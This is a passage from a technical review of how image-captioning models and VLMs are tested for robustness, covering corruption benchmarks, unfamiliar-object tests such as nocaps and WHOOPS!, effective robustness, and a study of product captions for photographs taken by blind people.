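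These are a few chosen examples, and they don't show whether misplaced attention causes the caption errors. If the encoder has already turned the door into vectors that don't resemble a door, the decoder has nothing correct to attend to, and the misplaced highlight is a result of the encoder's error. COCO includes outlines of its objects, so a tester could measure how much of the highlighted area falls inside the right outline over thousands of pictures, and check whether that share drops most when the caption is wrong.

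Chen and colleagues provide better evidence that the trouble starts in the encoder, though they collected it for another purpose. They built a second model with the same image encoder and a different language model, T5. At the strongest level, the two models scored as follows:

| CIDEr | With BART | With T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 115.0 | 111.5 |
| JPEG | 101.6 | 98.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 81.4 | 79.0 |
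| Glass blur | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| Zoom blur | 37.1 | 37.2 |

Switching the entire language model between BART and T5 changed the score under zoom blur by less than a tenth of a point, which suggests that the two recover about equally well from bad visual input. Endo and colleagues' JPEG results support this, since most of the loss there also came from the encoder. However, BART and T5 are both small by current standards, and a large language model might recover more information from the same damaged vectors, or invent more details.

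Loss of shape is another possible mechanism. Qiu and colleagues included style transfer because it breaks up both shapes and textures, and it lowered the CIDEr scores of BLIP and GRIT by nearly half. Zoom blur and heavy pixelation also destroy outlines. This explanation is plausible, but none of these corruptions changes shape alone. Style transfer also changes colours and textures, and pixelation removes small objects completely. Elastic distortion comes closer to isolating the effect of shape, because it bends outlines and leaves colour mostly unchanged, and it was only moderately harmful.

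Saxena and colleagues describe current VLMs as semantically strong but spatially fragile. Small displacements or resampling may disturb the patterns within the encoder's patches in ways that a person hardly notices, which would explain why mild glass blur did more harm than strong darkening. But CLIP-BART's encoder is a ResNet-101, an older kind of network that slides small filters across the whole picture instead of cutting it into patches. CLIP-BART still lost 43% to strong glass blur and 68% to strong zoom blur, so similar failures occur without patches, though patches may make them worse.

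A fault in the encoder is the best supported of these explanations, but any claim about which property of the picture the encoder depends on is still a guess.

### Better clean captions, larger drops

Fine-tuning can raise a captioner's score on clean images while increasing the share of that score it loses when images are corrupted. Chen and colleagues trained CLIP-BART on between 20% and 100% of the available data. With more data, its scores on clean images rose steadily, but the share it kept under corruption tended to fall.

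They conclude that more training data can reduce robustness, which is true if robustness is measured by the relative drop in score. But captions of degraded pictures can still improve if the clean score rises enough, so a larger drop alone is no reason to throw the extra data away.

The training method made surprisingly little difference. The 11 methods include adapters, which are small networks added to a mostly fixed model, and LoRA, which trains a compact correction to the existing parameters. At the strongest level of corruption, all 11 lost between 30% and 32% of their caption score on average. Full fine-tuning scored 115.0 on clean images and 78.7 on corrupted ones, while a compressed adapter that trained only 2.7% of the parameters scored 113.1 and 79.1. The gap on corrupted images is small enough to ignore. The loss ranged from 9% to 68% depending on the type of corruption, so effort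 is better spent on the images than on the training method.

### Newer models

Qiu and colleagues later added three models that rely on large language models: BLIP-2, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. These are hardly more robust overall than the older BLIP and GRIT. The appendix table doesn't name the score it uses, but its BLIP and GRIT rows match their ROUGE-L results. It gives average drops of 11.2% for LLaVA, 9.6% for BLIP-2 and 8.5% for MiniGPT-4, against 16.8% for BLIP and 14.2% for GRIT. Most of that gap comes from the same arithmetic error as before, and the corrected averages are 11.9% for BLIP and 9.1% for GRIT.

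The three newer models are vulnerable to different corruptions than BLIP and GRIT. Zoom blur lowered their scores by 15% to 19%, about half the drop for BLIP and GRIT, but snow lowered them by 14% to 18%, more than the 13% for BLIP and 8% for GRIT. Style transfer affected BLIP-2 slightly more than zoom blur did. Glass blur lowered MiniGPT-4's score by 8%, close to its average drop, so even in this study glass blur wasn't harmless for every model. MiniGPT-4's results call for some caution, because its clean score of 71.1 is oddly high for a model that tends to write long descriptions, and its row may use a different metric.

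Velayuthan and Tavakkoli tested eight models, including SmolVLM2 and PaliGemma 2, on degraded Flickr photographs in September 2025. Their results are hard to use, partly because the main table reports only one model for each combination of noise type and level. Under Gaussian noise, the model captions were more similar to the human ones at the high level (0.47) than at the low level (0.43), because SmolVLM wrote the low-level captions and BLIP-2 wrote the high-level ones. They name JPEG compression and motion blur as the hardest conditions, but the table has no row for JPEG, and its lowest score at the high level is for defocus blur.

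A few comparisons within one model are still valid. SmolVLM2's similarity score was 0.657 on clean photographs, 0.498 under medium Gaussian noise, 0.385 under mild zoom blur and 0.362 under strong motion blur. So blur lowered this model's score more than noise did, as it mostly did for BLIP. The losses are far larger than in the older studies, perhaps because the distortions are more severe. The planned Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of up to 100% of the brightness range, which would leave very little of the picture visible.

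VLM-RobustBench is the broadest test of recent models. Saxena and colleagues ran it on 11 open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. Its 133 settings consist of 42 corruptions at three levels each and seven changes, such as mirroring, that have no levels. The models answered multiple-choice questions and did not write captions.

Depending on the model, 64% to 91% of the mild corruption settings lowered MMBench accuracy by one percentage point or less. InternVL3.5-4B lost more than a tenth of its clean accuracy in only 13 of the 133 settings, and Qwen3-VL-4B in only five. A larger model didn't reliably help. The 14-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 still had 12 such failures, and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL had five, the same number as the 4-billion-parameter version. Zoom blur remained among the three most harmful corruptions at high strength, along with elastic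 distortion and enlargement. Turning the picture upside down did more damage than any of the other 39 corruptions.

These losses probably understate what the same corruptions would do to captions. Without the images, the nine models in the main comparison would still have answered about 41% of the MMBench questions correctly through guessing and general knowledge. They averaged 88% with clean images, so seeing the images added about 47 points. Saxena and colleagues therefore also divide each loss by this gain. Mild glass blur lowered the average by 8.1 points, which is 9% of the clean score but 17% of the gain from seeing the images.

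Chen and colleagues compared the tasks directly, using one model and the same corruptions. Under strong glass blur, CLIP-BART lost 43% of its caption score, 19% of its accuracy on open questions about pictures and 10% of its accuracy on judging whether a statement was true of two pictures. Part of that spread comes from the scoring, since CIDEr can fall to zero while guessing gets half of true-or-false judgments right. A question also gives the model a clue about what to look for. "What colour is the bus?" implies that there is a bus, which a captioner would have to recognise from the blurred photograph.

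## Testing unfamiliar subjects and styles of image

A blurred photograph can be compared with its sharp original, but a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar subject, such as an accordion, has no easier version. If a captioner does badly on it, the cause could be the accordion, a cluttered scene or reference captions with unusual wording. A test of unfamiliar content therefore needs a comparison group of familiar pictures that are as similar as possible in other respects.

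### nocaps: objects missing from COCO

The best-known test of this kind is *nocaps* (Agrawal, Desai and colleagues, 2018). Its 15,100 photographs, 4,500 for validation and 10,600 for testing, come from Open Images, a public collection with object labels. Crowd workers wrote 11 captions for each photograph. Ten are references, and scoring the eleventh against them gives a human baseline.

The test treats 119 object classes as familiar. These are COCO's 80 classes and 39 others, such as plates and trees, that COCO's captions mention more than 1,000 times. Another 394 classes count as novel. In-domain images contain only familiar classes (1,311 test images), out-of-domain images contain only novel ones (1,883), and near-domain images contain both (7,406).

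In a pilot study, a worker described a red panda as "A brown rodent climbing up a tree in the woods." Agrawal and colleagues therefore showed the workers the names of the objects in each picture. The resulting reference captions name rare objects more precisely than most people could without help, so a vague but true caption scores poorly. The people who wrote the human baseline captions also saw the object names.

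The table shows CIDEr scores on the validation images. The VinVL, BLIP-2 and CogVLM figures come from *CogVLM* (2023), which gives no in-domain or near-domain scores. The SmallCap figures come from *RORPCap* (2025).

| Captioner | In-domain | Near-domain | Out-of-domain | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown, trained on COCO | 78.1 | 57.7 | 31.3 | 55.3 |
| UpDown with words from a detector | 79.3 | 73.8 | 71.7 | 74.3 |
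| UpDown with the true object names | 84.2 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 83.3 |
| SmallCap | 80.2 | 77.0 | 64.3 | 75.2 |
| VinVL | | | 83.8 | 94.3 |
| BLIP-2 | | | 124.8 | 121.6 |
| CogVLM | | | 132.6 | 128.3 |
| People | 84.4 | 85.0 | 95.7 | 87.1 |

UpDown, a strong captioning model from 2018, replaced unfamiliar objects with familiar ones in its captions. It described a man with a gun as "holding a baseball bat" and a dolphin's fin as "A bird on the ocean in the ocean."

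To help UpDown, Agrawal and colleagues used constrained beam search, which forces the decoder to include words chosen from an object detector's output. Together with a stronger language component, this more than doubled the out-of-domain score, but it also produced phrases such as "a baseball rifle" and lowered the COCO score from 116.2 to 95.4. When they replaced the detector's object names with the true ones, the gap between the groups disappeared. UpDown's main weakness was therefore naming the objects, since it could write a passable sentence once it had the names. The result makes the method look a little better than it is, because CIDEr gives rare names a lot of weight.

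### Whether the gap has closed

For large models trained on web data, CIDEr no longer shows an obvious gap. CogVLM scores higher on out-of-domain images than overall. But people do too, so the fairer comparison divides each model's score by the human one. These are the results on the test images:

| Captioner | Out-of-domain, share of human score | Overall, share of human score |
|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 33% | 64% |
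| VinVL | 85% | 108% |
| CogVLM | 140% | 148% |

By this measure a small gap remains, but it may not mean much because the overall CIDEr is not an average of the group scores. CIDEr's word weights depend on which images are scored together, so a captioner can score higher overall than on any single group. *Adjudicated Captioning* (2026) reports that the captioner IFCap scores 70.1, 72.5 and 72.1 on the three groups but 74.0 overall. IFCap's results also show that a captioner can be equally mediocre on all three groups.

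Broader training data seem to have closed most of the gap between scores on in-domain and out-of-domain images. SmallCap, which was trained on COCO captions, still scores 16 points lower on out-of-domain images. The original nocaps rules barred training on human-written image captions other than COCO's and put models that used extra data on a separate leaderboard. The rules were meant to test whether a captioner could describe objects it had learned only from labels. The later scores mostly show that web data include objects such as accordions and dolphins.

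Progress on nocaps has also become hard to interpret. *PaliGemma 2* (2024) reports only overall CIDEr scores, 123.1 and 123.5 at two image sizes, which are about the same as those of the best models of 2022. All of these are far above the human score of 87, but they don't show that the models recognize more in images than people do, because a captioner that reliably produces the most typical wording can beat any individual person on CIDEr.

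### What counts as unfamiliar to a web-trained model

It was easy to tell which objects were unfamiliar to UpDown, because its captions came from 118,000 known images. The training set described in *BLIP-2* (2023) has 129 million, of which 115 million are from LAION, a collection of web images with their accompanying text. The "novel" classes in nocaps include tigers and lemons, which such a collection must contain many times over. Developers of commercial VLMs mostly don't publish their training data, so a tester can't establish that any subject is new to them. Three substitutes are practical, each with a weakness:

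- **Photographs taken after the training cutoff.** The model can't have trained on these files, but a new photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog. The most useful subjects are products, vehicles and buildings that did not exist before the cutoff. A good caption describes what is visible and reads any name printed on the object. The tester should switch off web search and go by the date of the photograph, not of the upload.
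- **Rare object classes.** The tester can count how often each object's name occurs in a public collection such as LAION and pick the rarest. This assumes that the undisclosed data are similar. Some things are also common in pictures but rarely mentioned, such as skirting boards.
- **Private collections.** A museum's unpublished archive or a factory's inspection photographs are unlikely to be in the training data, though similar objects may be. Before sending them to a commercial service, the tester should check that the provider won't train on them.

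Each set of unfamiliar images needs a familiar comparison group from the same source. For new products, this group could be packets of long-established brands, photographed with the same phone on the same table. A difference between the two groups then reflects the products rather than the phone or the table.

### Contamination of public test sets

If a model has trained on a test set's images or captions, the test set is contaminated and the score partly measures memorization. The nocaps photographs and validation captions are public, but the test captions are not, and *EVCap* (2023) describes having to submit generated captions to the leaderboard to get a score.

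This arrangement allows a rough check for memorisation, because a model that had memorised the validation captions should lose more than people do when it moves to the test images. CogVLM's out-of-domain score fell by 4.6 points, from 132.6 to 128.0, while the human score fell by 4.1, so there is no sign of memorisation. LEMON, another large captioner, fell by 10.1 points. Memorisation could cause a drop like that, but so could choosing settings that happened to suit the validation images. The check also can't detect training on the photographs with other captions, because that would help equally on both sets.

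Contamination can distort the tests of blur and compression too. If a model has memorized a COCO photograph and its caption, it may reproduce the caption from a degraded copy that it couldn't otherwise describe, which would make the measured drop in caption quality too small. Using new photographs is the simplest way to avoid this.

### WHOOPS!: familiar objects in unlikely combinations

A picture can be unfamiliar even if everything in it is common. In *Breaking Common Sense*, Bitton-Guetta, Bitton and colleagues (2023) tested this with WHOOPS!, a set of 500 images that 30 designers made with image generators. The designers began with a likely combination, such as Albert Einstein holding a notebook, and changed one part to make it unlikely, such as replacing the notebook with a smartphone. They needed around 25 attempts per image, and checked with other people that the oddity was clear.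 Crowd workers then wrote five captions for each image. The captions only had to describe the picture, not explain why it was odd.

People judged only 49% of BLIP-2's captions correct, although the model scored a CIDEr of 120 on the set without training on it. That score is close to its 121.6 on nocaps, though CIDEr scores from different sets aren't strictly comparable.

This result is convincing because the researchers compared 100 of the odd images with ordinary ones. For each, they generated a version with the strange element replaced and found a similar real photograph. People accepted 89% of the captions for both the ordinary generated images and the photographs, so the odd combinations, rather than the artificial look of the images, explain most of the drop in caption quality. BLIP-2 described the ordinary generated image correctly and the odd one wrongly in 43 of the 100 sets, while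 the reverse happened in two.

Incorrect captions typically describe the usual scene. One image showed ice skates on the wooden floor of a basketball court, and BLIP-2 wrote "a person is skating on an ice rink". Such a caption loses few CIDEr points, as with the sleeping cat in the earlier example. The language prior also favors usual descriptions. The set includes pairs of true captions, one detailed and one vague, such as a panda hunting for salmon and a bear hunting for fish. A language model given no image rated the vague caption as more likely in 85% of cases.

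BLIP-2 dates from early 2023, so the 49% figure is a poor guide to current captioners, which may do much better. The images have also been public since then, so newer models may have trained on them. A new test should use the same method with new images, pairing each odd picture with an ordinary one.

The same design works for styles of image. To test paintings, the tester would compare photographs of ordinary subjects with paintings of the same subjects, then add paintings of unusual subjects. Without the paintings of ordinary subjects, a bad result could be due to either the style or the subject.

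### Specialist images: app screens

A captioner that does badly on screenshots may be receiving them too small, so a tester should try larger images before blaming unfamiliar content. In WidgetCaps, the captioner describes one element of an app's screen, such as a button, given a box around it. *PaliGemma* (2024) reports that, after training on this task, its model reached a CIDEr of 140.2 on the validation set with images 224 pixels wide and 155.2 with images 448 pixels wide. On COCO, the same increase in size raised the model's score only from 141.9 to 144.6.

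A ten-point difference between published WidgetCaps scores may come from how the models were evaluated rather than from the models themselves. *PaliGemma* notes that the scores of two earlier models, 153.0 and 159.8, were reported as test results but came from the validation set. A third model, ScreenAI, had a published score of 167 because its developers had used only one of the five reference captions. With all five, it scored 156.4.

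All of these models were trained on WidgetCaps, so their scores don't show how well a captioner describes unfamiliar screenshots. To measure that, a tester would also need their scores from before this training.

For specialist subjects, scoring a caption's facts is usually better than scoring its sentences. Berger and colleagues note that tests of medical captioning often extract the relevant information, such as a list of diseases, from both the model's caption and the reference, then compare the two. A test on app screens could compare lists of what each button does.

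### A loss of content or a change of wording

When a captioner moves from one dataset to another, its CIDEr score can fall sharply even if it recognizes what is in the images just as well. Berger and colleagues show one image with several valid captions that have no content words in common. If the reference captions in the new dataset follow different conventions, the captioner loses points for its wording.

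The size of this effect is clearest in the results for *GIT* (2022) on Flickr30K, a set of photographs of everyday activities.

| Flickr30K examples used for training | GIT's CIDEr |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6 |
| 16 | 78.0 |
| 290 | 86.6 |
| All | 98.5 |

GIT scores 144.8 on COCO after training on COCO. Comparing that with 49.6 would give a relative drop of 66%, as large as the drop that zoom blur caused in BLIP. Yet 16 examples recovered more than half of what full training could. Sixteen photographs can't teach a model to recognise people and bicycles, so most of that gain must come from learning how the captions are written. This is an inference, since nobody checked whether the first captions were true, but the numbers are hard to explain otherwise.

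WHOOPS! reports a more extreme case, in which a model called OFA scored zero, often because it wrote variations of "digital art selected for the #". The score is therefore almost no evidence of what OFA could recognise.

Wording probably accounts for part of UpDown's loss on nocaps as well. UpDown scored 116.2 on COCO, well above the human 85.4, but only 78.1 on the in-domain images of nocaps, where people scored 84.4. The objects in those images were familiar, and people did about equally well on both sets, so UpDown seems to have lost the advantage of having learned the typical wording of COCO captions. Wording doesn't explain the whole loss, because the nocaps images are also more crowded, averaging 4.0 object classes to COCO's 2.9.

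CIDEr-D's length penalty causes the same confusion when a current VLM writes 60 accurate words about a picture whose reference captions have 11. But length isn't purely a matter of style, since a longer caption can also contain more errors. *CaptionSmiths* (2025) shows a long caption of a cat that is mostly accurate but includes a false detail about the tail.

The cleanest way to separate the effect of the new reference captions from that of the unfamiliar pictures is to have the people who captioned the new pictures also caption some ordinary COCO photographs. In an invented example with the same number of references each time, a model scores 120 on those photographs with COCO's own references, 80 on the same photographs with the new references, and 72 on the unfamiliar pictures with the new references. Of the 48-point drop, 40 points come from the references, because the photographs and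 the model's captions stayed the same. The unfamiliar pictures account for at most the other 8. If that is too much work, the tester can ask the model for one short sentence, put a few examples of the desired style in the prompt, and have people mark a sample of the captions as true or false.

### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, raised another objection to comparing raw drops. Models that do better on the standard test usually do better on unfamiliar images too, so a higher score on unfamiliar images may only reflect a better model in general. They define effective robustness as the part that the standard score does not predict:

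ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the typical shifted accuracy for models with the same standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues estimate β by transforming the accuracies to stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, then fitting a line through the results of ordinary models.

In their example, model A's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and model B's from 90% to 76%. If the line predicted 70% for A and 79% for B (invented figures), A would have an effective robustness of +5 points and B of −3, even though B is still slightly more accurate on the shifted images.

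Across 204 image classifiers, accuracy on the original ImageNet test set almost perfectly predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of that test set. Most techniques intended to increase robustness did not raise accuracy above the level this relationship predicted. Only training on larger and more varied data did so across several types of distribution shift, and not always. The gains were small. One model trained on 11,000 object classes exceeded its predicted accuracy by 2.1 percentage points.

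A model's effective robustness can rise even as its accuracy on shifted images falls. Models trained to resist deliberate attacks had an effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test with video frames, but their accuracy on the shifted frames was 8.5 points lower than that of comparable ordinary models. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted images.

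Effective robustness is attractive for captioning because it shows whether a loss is unusual for a captioner of that quality. The relative drop used by Qiu and colleagues doesn't show this, though it needs only two scores. Effective robustness requires fitting a line to the scores of ordinary models, and Taori and colleagues had 78 of them. They also used test sets whose labels people had checked, so that a perfect classifier would show no substantial gap in accuracy between them. But on nocaps, the human score differs between groups of images.

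Training data are a bigger obstacle. Shi, Carlini and Balashankar (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, argue that effective robustness is misleading when the models compared were trained on different data. Earlier studies had found surprisingly high effective robustness in models like CLIP, using ImageNet as the only standard test. ImageNet matches the training data of a model trained on it, but not of one trained on the web. When Shi and colleagues controlled for accuracy on several standard tests that together covered the models' training data, the gains shrank. If a VLM's training data are undisclosed, researchers don't know which standard tests would cover them.

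Effective robustness is also unstable when only a few captioners are compared. LEMON scores lower than SimVLM on COCO (139.1 against 143.3) but 5.0 points higher on the out-of-domain validation images of nocaps, so it has more effective robustness relative to any upward-sloping trend line. On the test images, its lead is 0.6 points. The measure is worth using to compare a few dozen captioners trained on the same captions. For choosing between three commercial services, the scores themselves are more useful, alongside a human score on each set of pictures.

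Taori and colleagues also found that classifiers that withstood artificial noise, blur and similar changes were often no better than other classifiers on unaltered photographs that differed from their training images. Captioners could plausibly behave the same way, though these studies did not test them. If they do, good results on corruption tests are weak evidence that a captioner can handle unfamiliar pictures.

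## Testing on photographs taken by blind people

Blind people often photograph something to find out what it is. They cannot check the picture before sending it, and it tends to be both degraded and unlike the pictures in COCO. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018) lists blur, poor light and a finger over the lens among the reasons a photograph may not show what the person is asking about. These photographs are the most direct test of a captioner intended for accessibility, because their faults have the strengths and combinations that real users produce. However, they have no clean originals for comparison.

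### VizWiz-Captions and its quality labels

The main public collection of captioned photographs taken by blind people is VizWiz-Captions, which Gurari, Zhao and colleagues (2020) describe in *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind*. Its 39,181 photographs come from VizWiz, a phone app through which blind people sent pictures to remote human helpers. About 84% of the pictures came with a spoken question, and 63% contain visible text. Only 54% of the 3,000 most common words in the captions are also among the 3,000 most common in COCO's.

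Gurari and colleagues paid five crowdworkers to caption each picture. The workers had to describe whatever might matter to a blind person and leave out any quality problems. If a picture was too bad to describe, they could press a button that entered a fixed sentence saying so. Nobody pressed it for 68.5% of the pictures, and all five workers pressed it for 2.2%.

For *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (Chiu, Zhao and Gurari, 2020), crowdworkers also ticked the faults they saw in each picture. A label counts if at least two of the five workers chose it. The last column shows how many of the pictures with each fault were also labelled unrecognizable. The values for framing and blur are calculated from other published shares.

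| Fault | Share of all pictures | Unrecognizable among these |
|---|---|---|
| Bad framing | 55.6% | about 19% |
| Blur | 41.0% | about 26% |
| Needs rotating | 17.5% | 8% |
| Too dark | 5.6% | just over 40% |
| Too bright | 5.3% | just over 40% |
| Something in the way | 3.6% | just over 40% |

With a threshold of two votes, 14.8% of the pictures count as unrecognizable. With three, 9% would, so a tester who quotes either figure should also give the threshold. The labels are also partly subjective. Only 51.6% of the pictures lack a valid "no flaws" label, yet 55.6% have a framing fault, so some pictures must have both a "no flaws" label and a framing fault.

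ImageNet-C does not include bad framing, the most common fault in this table, or rotation or obstruction. In *Quality-agnostic Image Captioning to Safely Assist People with Vision Impairment*, Yu, Nikandrou and colleagues (2023) trained a captioner on artificial versions of these faults. They cropped up to 20% from each side for bad framing, cut out a patch for an obstruction, and rotated pictures by up to 45 degrees or flipped them vertically. These are rough approximations. Phone pictures are often rotated by 90 degrees, and flipping a picture mirrors its text, which rotation does not. A random crop of a well-composed photograph may remove only background, while a badly aimed camera can miss the name of the product.

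Chiu and colleagues found that five automatic image-quality scores couldn't separate the recognizable pictures from the unrecognizable ones. One reason they suggest is that natural faults look different from the artificial distortions often used to develop such scores. Their other explanation, that an ugly picture can still show its subject clearly, is at least as plausible.

### How the worst pictures dropped out

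Gurari and colleagues excluded the fixed sentence about severe quality issues from both training and evaluation. Pictures that all five workers found unreadable therefore had no reference captions and were left out of the test. The training data also contains no examples of the right response to an unreadable picture.

The bad pictures that remained lowered the scores. AoANet, one of the strongest captioners tested, had a CIDEr score of 64.3 on pictures that all five workers could describe, 56.0 where one or two gave up, and 44.3 where three or four did. BLEU-1, which counts shared single words, fell from 69.8 to 36.0. Part of this drop may come from the scoring, because BLEU accepts a match with any reference caption and the hardest pictures have only one or two left.

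Another result shows that these scores are a poor measure of what a user needs. AoANet could not read text, yet it scored higher on pictures with text (CIDEr 62.7) than on pictures without it (52.5). Gurari and colleagues suggest that captions of packaging follow a few easy patterns, such as "a box of ... on ...". A captioner can match the pattern without identifying what is in the box.

### What users ask for and which errors they meet

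Kapil Garg and colleagues presented *It's trained by non-disabled people* in 2026 at CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction. They began by surveying 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States in March 2025, all of whom already used AI tools to describe images. More than 80% had a university degree, so the group isn't typical of blind people in general. About three quarters used AI to identify products at least once a week. The most common tools were the accessibility apps Be My AI and Seeing AI, followed by the captioning built into screen readers.

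Roughly two thirds of respondents would mostly or always rely on AI alone to read a food label or identify a toiletry or an unknown item at home. More than 45% would do so for a medication label, and 37% for allergen information. When privacy mattered most, 56% leaned towards AI, often because asking a person would be embarrassing, but 53% preferred human help when safety mattered most.

Respondents rated how often they met each kind of error, from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently):

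| Error in the caption | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Accurate, but lacks critical information | 3.82 |
| Only partly correct | 3.32 |
| Not accurate | 3.24 |
| Adds incorrect details | 3.01 |
| Completely made up | 2.66 |

One person learned that a package contained "beans" but not which kind. Another was told that canned pears were peaches, in a household where the husband is very allergic to peaches. The ratings probably understate how many captions were false, because people can report only the errors they noticed. Someone who asked for a flavour will notice if the caption omits it, but may accept a wrong one.

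### The product test

For the test itself, Garg and colleagues took photographs from the training part of VizWiz-Captions and narrowed them down in four steps:

1. They kept pictures with visible text that no more than two of the five crowdworkers had called unrecognizable. This left 14,398 of 23,431.
2. They formed a group without faults, in which at least four workers had seen none (2,599 pictures), and a group with faults, in which at least four workers agreed on one (5,432).
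3. They looked through both groups for single packaged products, which left 729 pictures without faults and 1,696 with faults.
4. They wrote down the product, brand and variety in each picture, such as soup, Campbell's and low-sodium. A second researcher checked every entry, and they dropped any picture whose product remained uncertain.

The final set has 729 pictures without faults and 1,130 with them. Four VLMs captioned every picture, producing 7,436 captions in total: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B and the Allen Institute for AI's Molmo 72B.

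Four researchers marked the captions by hand without knowing which model had written each one or which faults crowdworkers had reported. A caption counted as correct only if it gave the product, brand and variety and contained no serious error. They accepted "soft drink" for "soda", but not "grilled chicken" for "fried chicken". Before dividing up the work, all four marked the same 200 captions. Their agreement was 0.859 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

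| Share of captions correct | Pictures | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Any fault | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| One fault | 460 | 82.8% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 48.3% |
| Several faults | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

GPT-4.1 made errors in 1.5% of its captions for photographs without faults and 25.1% for photographs with them, about 17 times the rate. The loss of accuracy is much larger than most in VLM-RobustBench, where mild corruptions added by software usually lowered recent models' scores by a point or less. The tasks explain some of the difference, since a model can misread a detail and still answer a multiple-choice question correctly, but one misread word of small print makes a caption wrong. Combined faults also matter, because 59% of the faulty photographs had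 several.

The errors were often close to the truth. For a twelve-pack of Sprite Zero with the brand name cut off, GPT-4.1 wrote Dr Pepper Zero and the other three models wrote Pepsi. All four also failed to identify a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, in a blurred picture that was rotated 90 degrees and cut off half of the first letter. Three of the four identified it in a nearly identical picture that showed the whole M. The visible M may explain the improvement, but so could chance, because each model wrote only one caption per picture and the captions were partly random.

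### What the regression says about each fault

Because faults occur together, Garg and colleagues used a logistic regression to estimate their separate effects. It works with odds, the number of correct captions for each wrong one. GPT-4.1 got 718 of the pictures without faults right and 11 wrong, so its odds were about 65 to 1. The regression has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × blur + b₂ × framing + b₃ × rotation + other terms

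where p is the probability of a correct caption. Each fault is 1 if present and 0 if not, and a coefficient b multiplies the odds by eᵇ. The other terms cover the model, the type of label, and combinations of these with the faults and of the faults with each other.

The coefficient for blur is −2.14, which means that blur lowers the odds of a correct caption by 88.3%. Bad framing lowers them by 84.5% and rotation by 79.5%. The probability of a correct caption falls by less. According to the regression, it is 97% for a picture without faults, 82% with blur, 86% with bad framing and 89% with rotation. These estimates apply strictly to GPT-4.1, the regression's baseline, and to pictures with only one fault. Other models react differently, and Molmo had particular trouble with rotation.

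GPT-4.1's actual results show what happens when faults combine:

| Faults | Pictures | Correct | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 65 |
| Rotation | 55 | 89.1% | 8.2 |
| Framing | 250 | 83.6% | 5.1 |
| Blur | 143 | 78.3% | 3.6 |
| Framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4% | 3.4 |
| Blur and framing | 242 | 71.1% | 2.5 |
| Blur, framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 1.8 |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 1.3 |

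In the regression, a second fault has less effect than it would have alone. Garg and colleagues interpret this to mean that further damage makes little difference once a picture is bad enough, but that interpretation depends on measuring the effect in odds rather than accuracy. Rotation divides GPT-4.1's odds of being correct by 8 when the picture has no other fault, and by only 2.7 when it is already blurred. Accuracy, however, falls by 9 points in the first case and 21 in the second. Only 75 pictures are both blurred and rotated, so the 21-point figure is uncertain, but rotation clearly still reduces accuracy on blurred pictures.

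The ranking of the faults also depends on how severe each one tends to be in these photographs, because a fault counts as present whether it is slight or severe. A different phone could change the order. Still, the ranking roughly matches the impressions of surveyed users, who thought framing and blur affected captions most and rotation least.

Rounded labels had no clear effect by themselves, although respondents complained about bottles and cans. The complaints were mostly about reading all the text around a bottle, whereas the test required only the name and variety.

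### How far the conclusions hold

The test leaves out the pictures that people couldn't identify. Each of its 1,130 faulty pictures got at most one "unrecognizable" vote from five crowdworkers, while 14.8% of all VizWiz pictures got two or more. The last selection step alone removed a third of the faulty product photographs, apparently mostly because the researchers couldn't be sure what the product was. If the test had kept these photographs and GPT-4.1 had failed on all of them, its accuracy on faulty pictures would have been about 50% instead of 75%. That is the worst case for these photographs, and the right caption for many of them would have been that the product is unreadable.

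Calling the remaining pictures "identifiable by people" is also generous, because the researchers had the crowdworkers' captions, could search the web for similar packaging, and spent more than three months on the annotation. A sighted volunteer who glances at a picture once to help a blind person would presumably make mistakes too. Without a human score under those conditions, the 25% error rate doesn't show how far GPT-4.1 is behind such a volunteer.

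Other choices make the contrast between the two groups sharper than it would be in daily use. About 44% of the pictures that passed the first step fell into neither group, because the workers disagreed about their faults. The researchers then removed anything with even a slight blur from the group without faults. The mix of products also differs, as 46% of the pictures without faults show a product with only a rounded label, compared with 25% of those with faults. The faults may therefore not account for all of the 24-point drop, though it is hard to see what else could cause most of it. A tester could check this by buying some of the same products and photographing each one both well and badly.

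Garg and colleagues also told the models to give the brand, variety and other details in clear, direct language, and not to mention blur or say that an object was only partly visible. These instructions discourage a model from expressing uncertainty, so an app with a more cautious prompt might produce fewer confident errors and more incomplete captions.

The scores couldn't show such an improvement, because incomplete and false captions both count as incorrect. For a blurred pot of Yoplait yogurt, GPT-4.1 described an aluminium can with a pink top and said that it couldn't identify the brand or variety. Gemini described a Godiva chocolate, Llama a can of Dr Pepper and Molmo a bag of coffee. All four captions got the same mark, although the first would at least have warned the reader that details were missing. Future tests should count missing and false details separately.

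The four models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages don't show how well current models perform. Newer models probably do better, and because the annotated pictures are public, testing one mainly requires marking 1,859 captions. But the photographs and their crowdsourced captions had been public for years before the study, so models may have trained on them, which could inflate the scores. New photographs from current users would avoid this problem and reflect today's phones and packaging.

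### Whether users notice a wrong caption

A wrong caption does less harm if the reader catches it. In Garg and colleagues' survey, more than half of respondents rarely or never checked a product caption with a sighted person. Some found errors only through their consequences, including one who called the pharmacy because a prescription was taking too long to finish.

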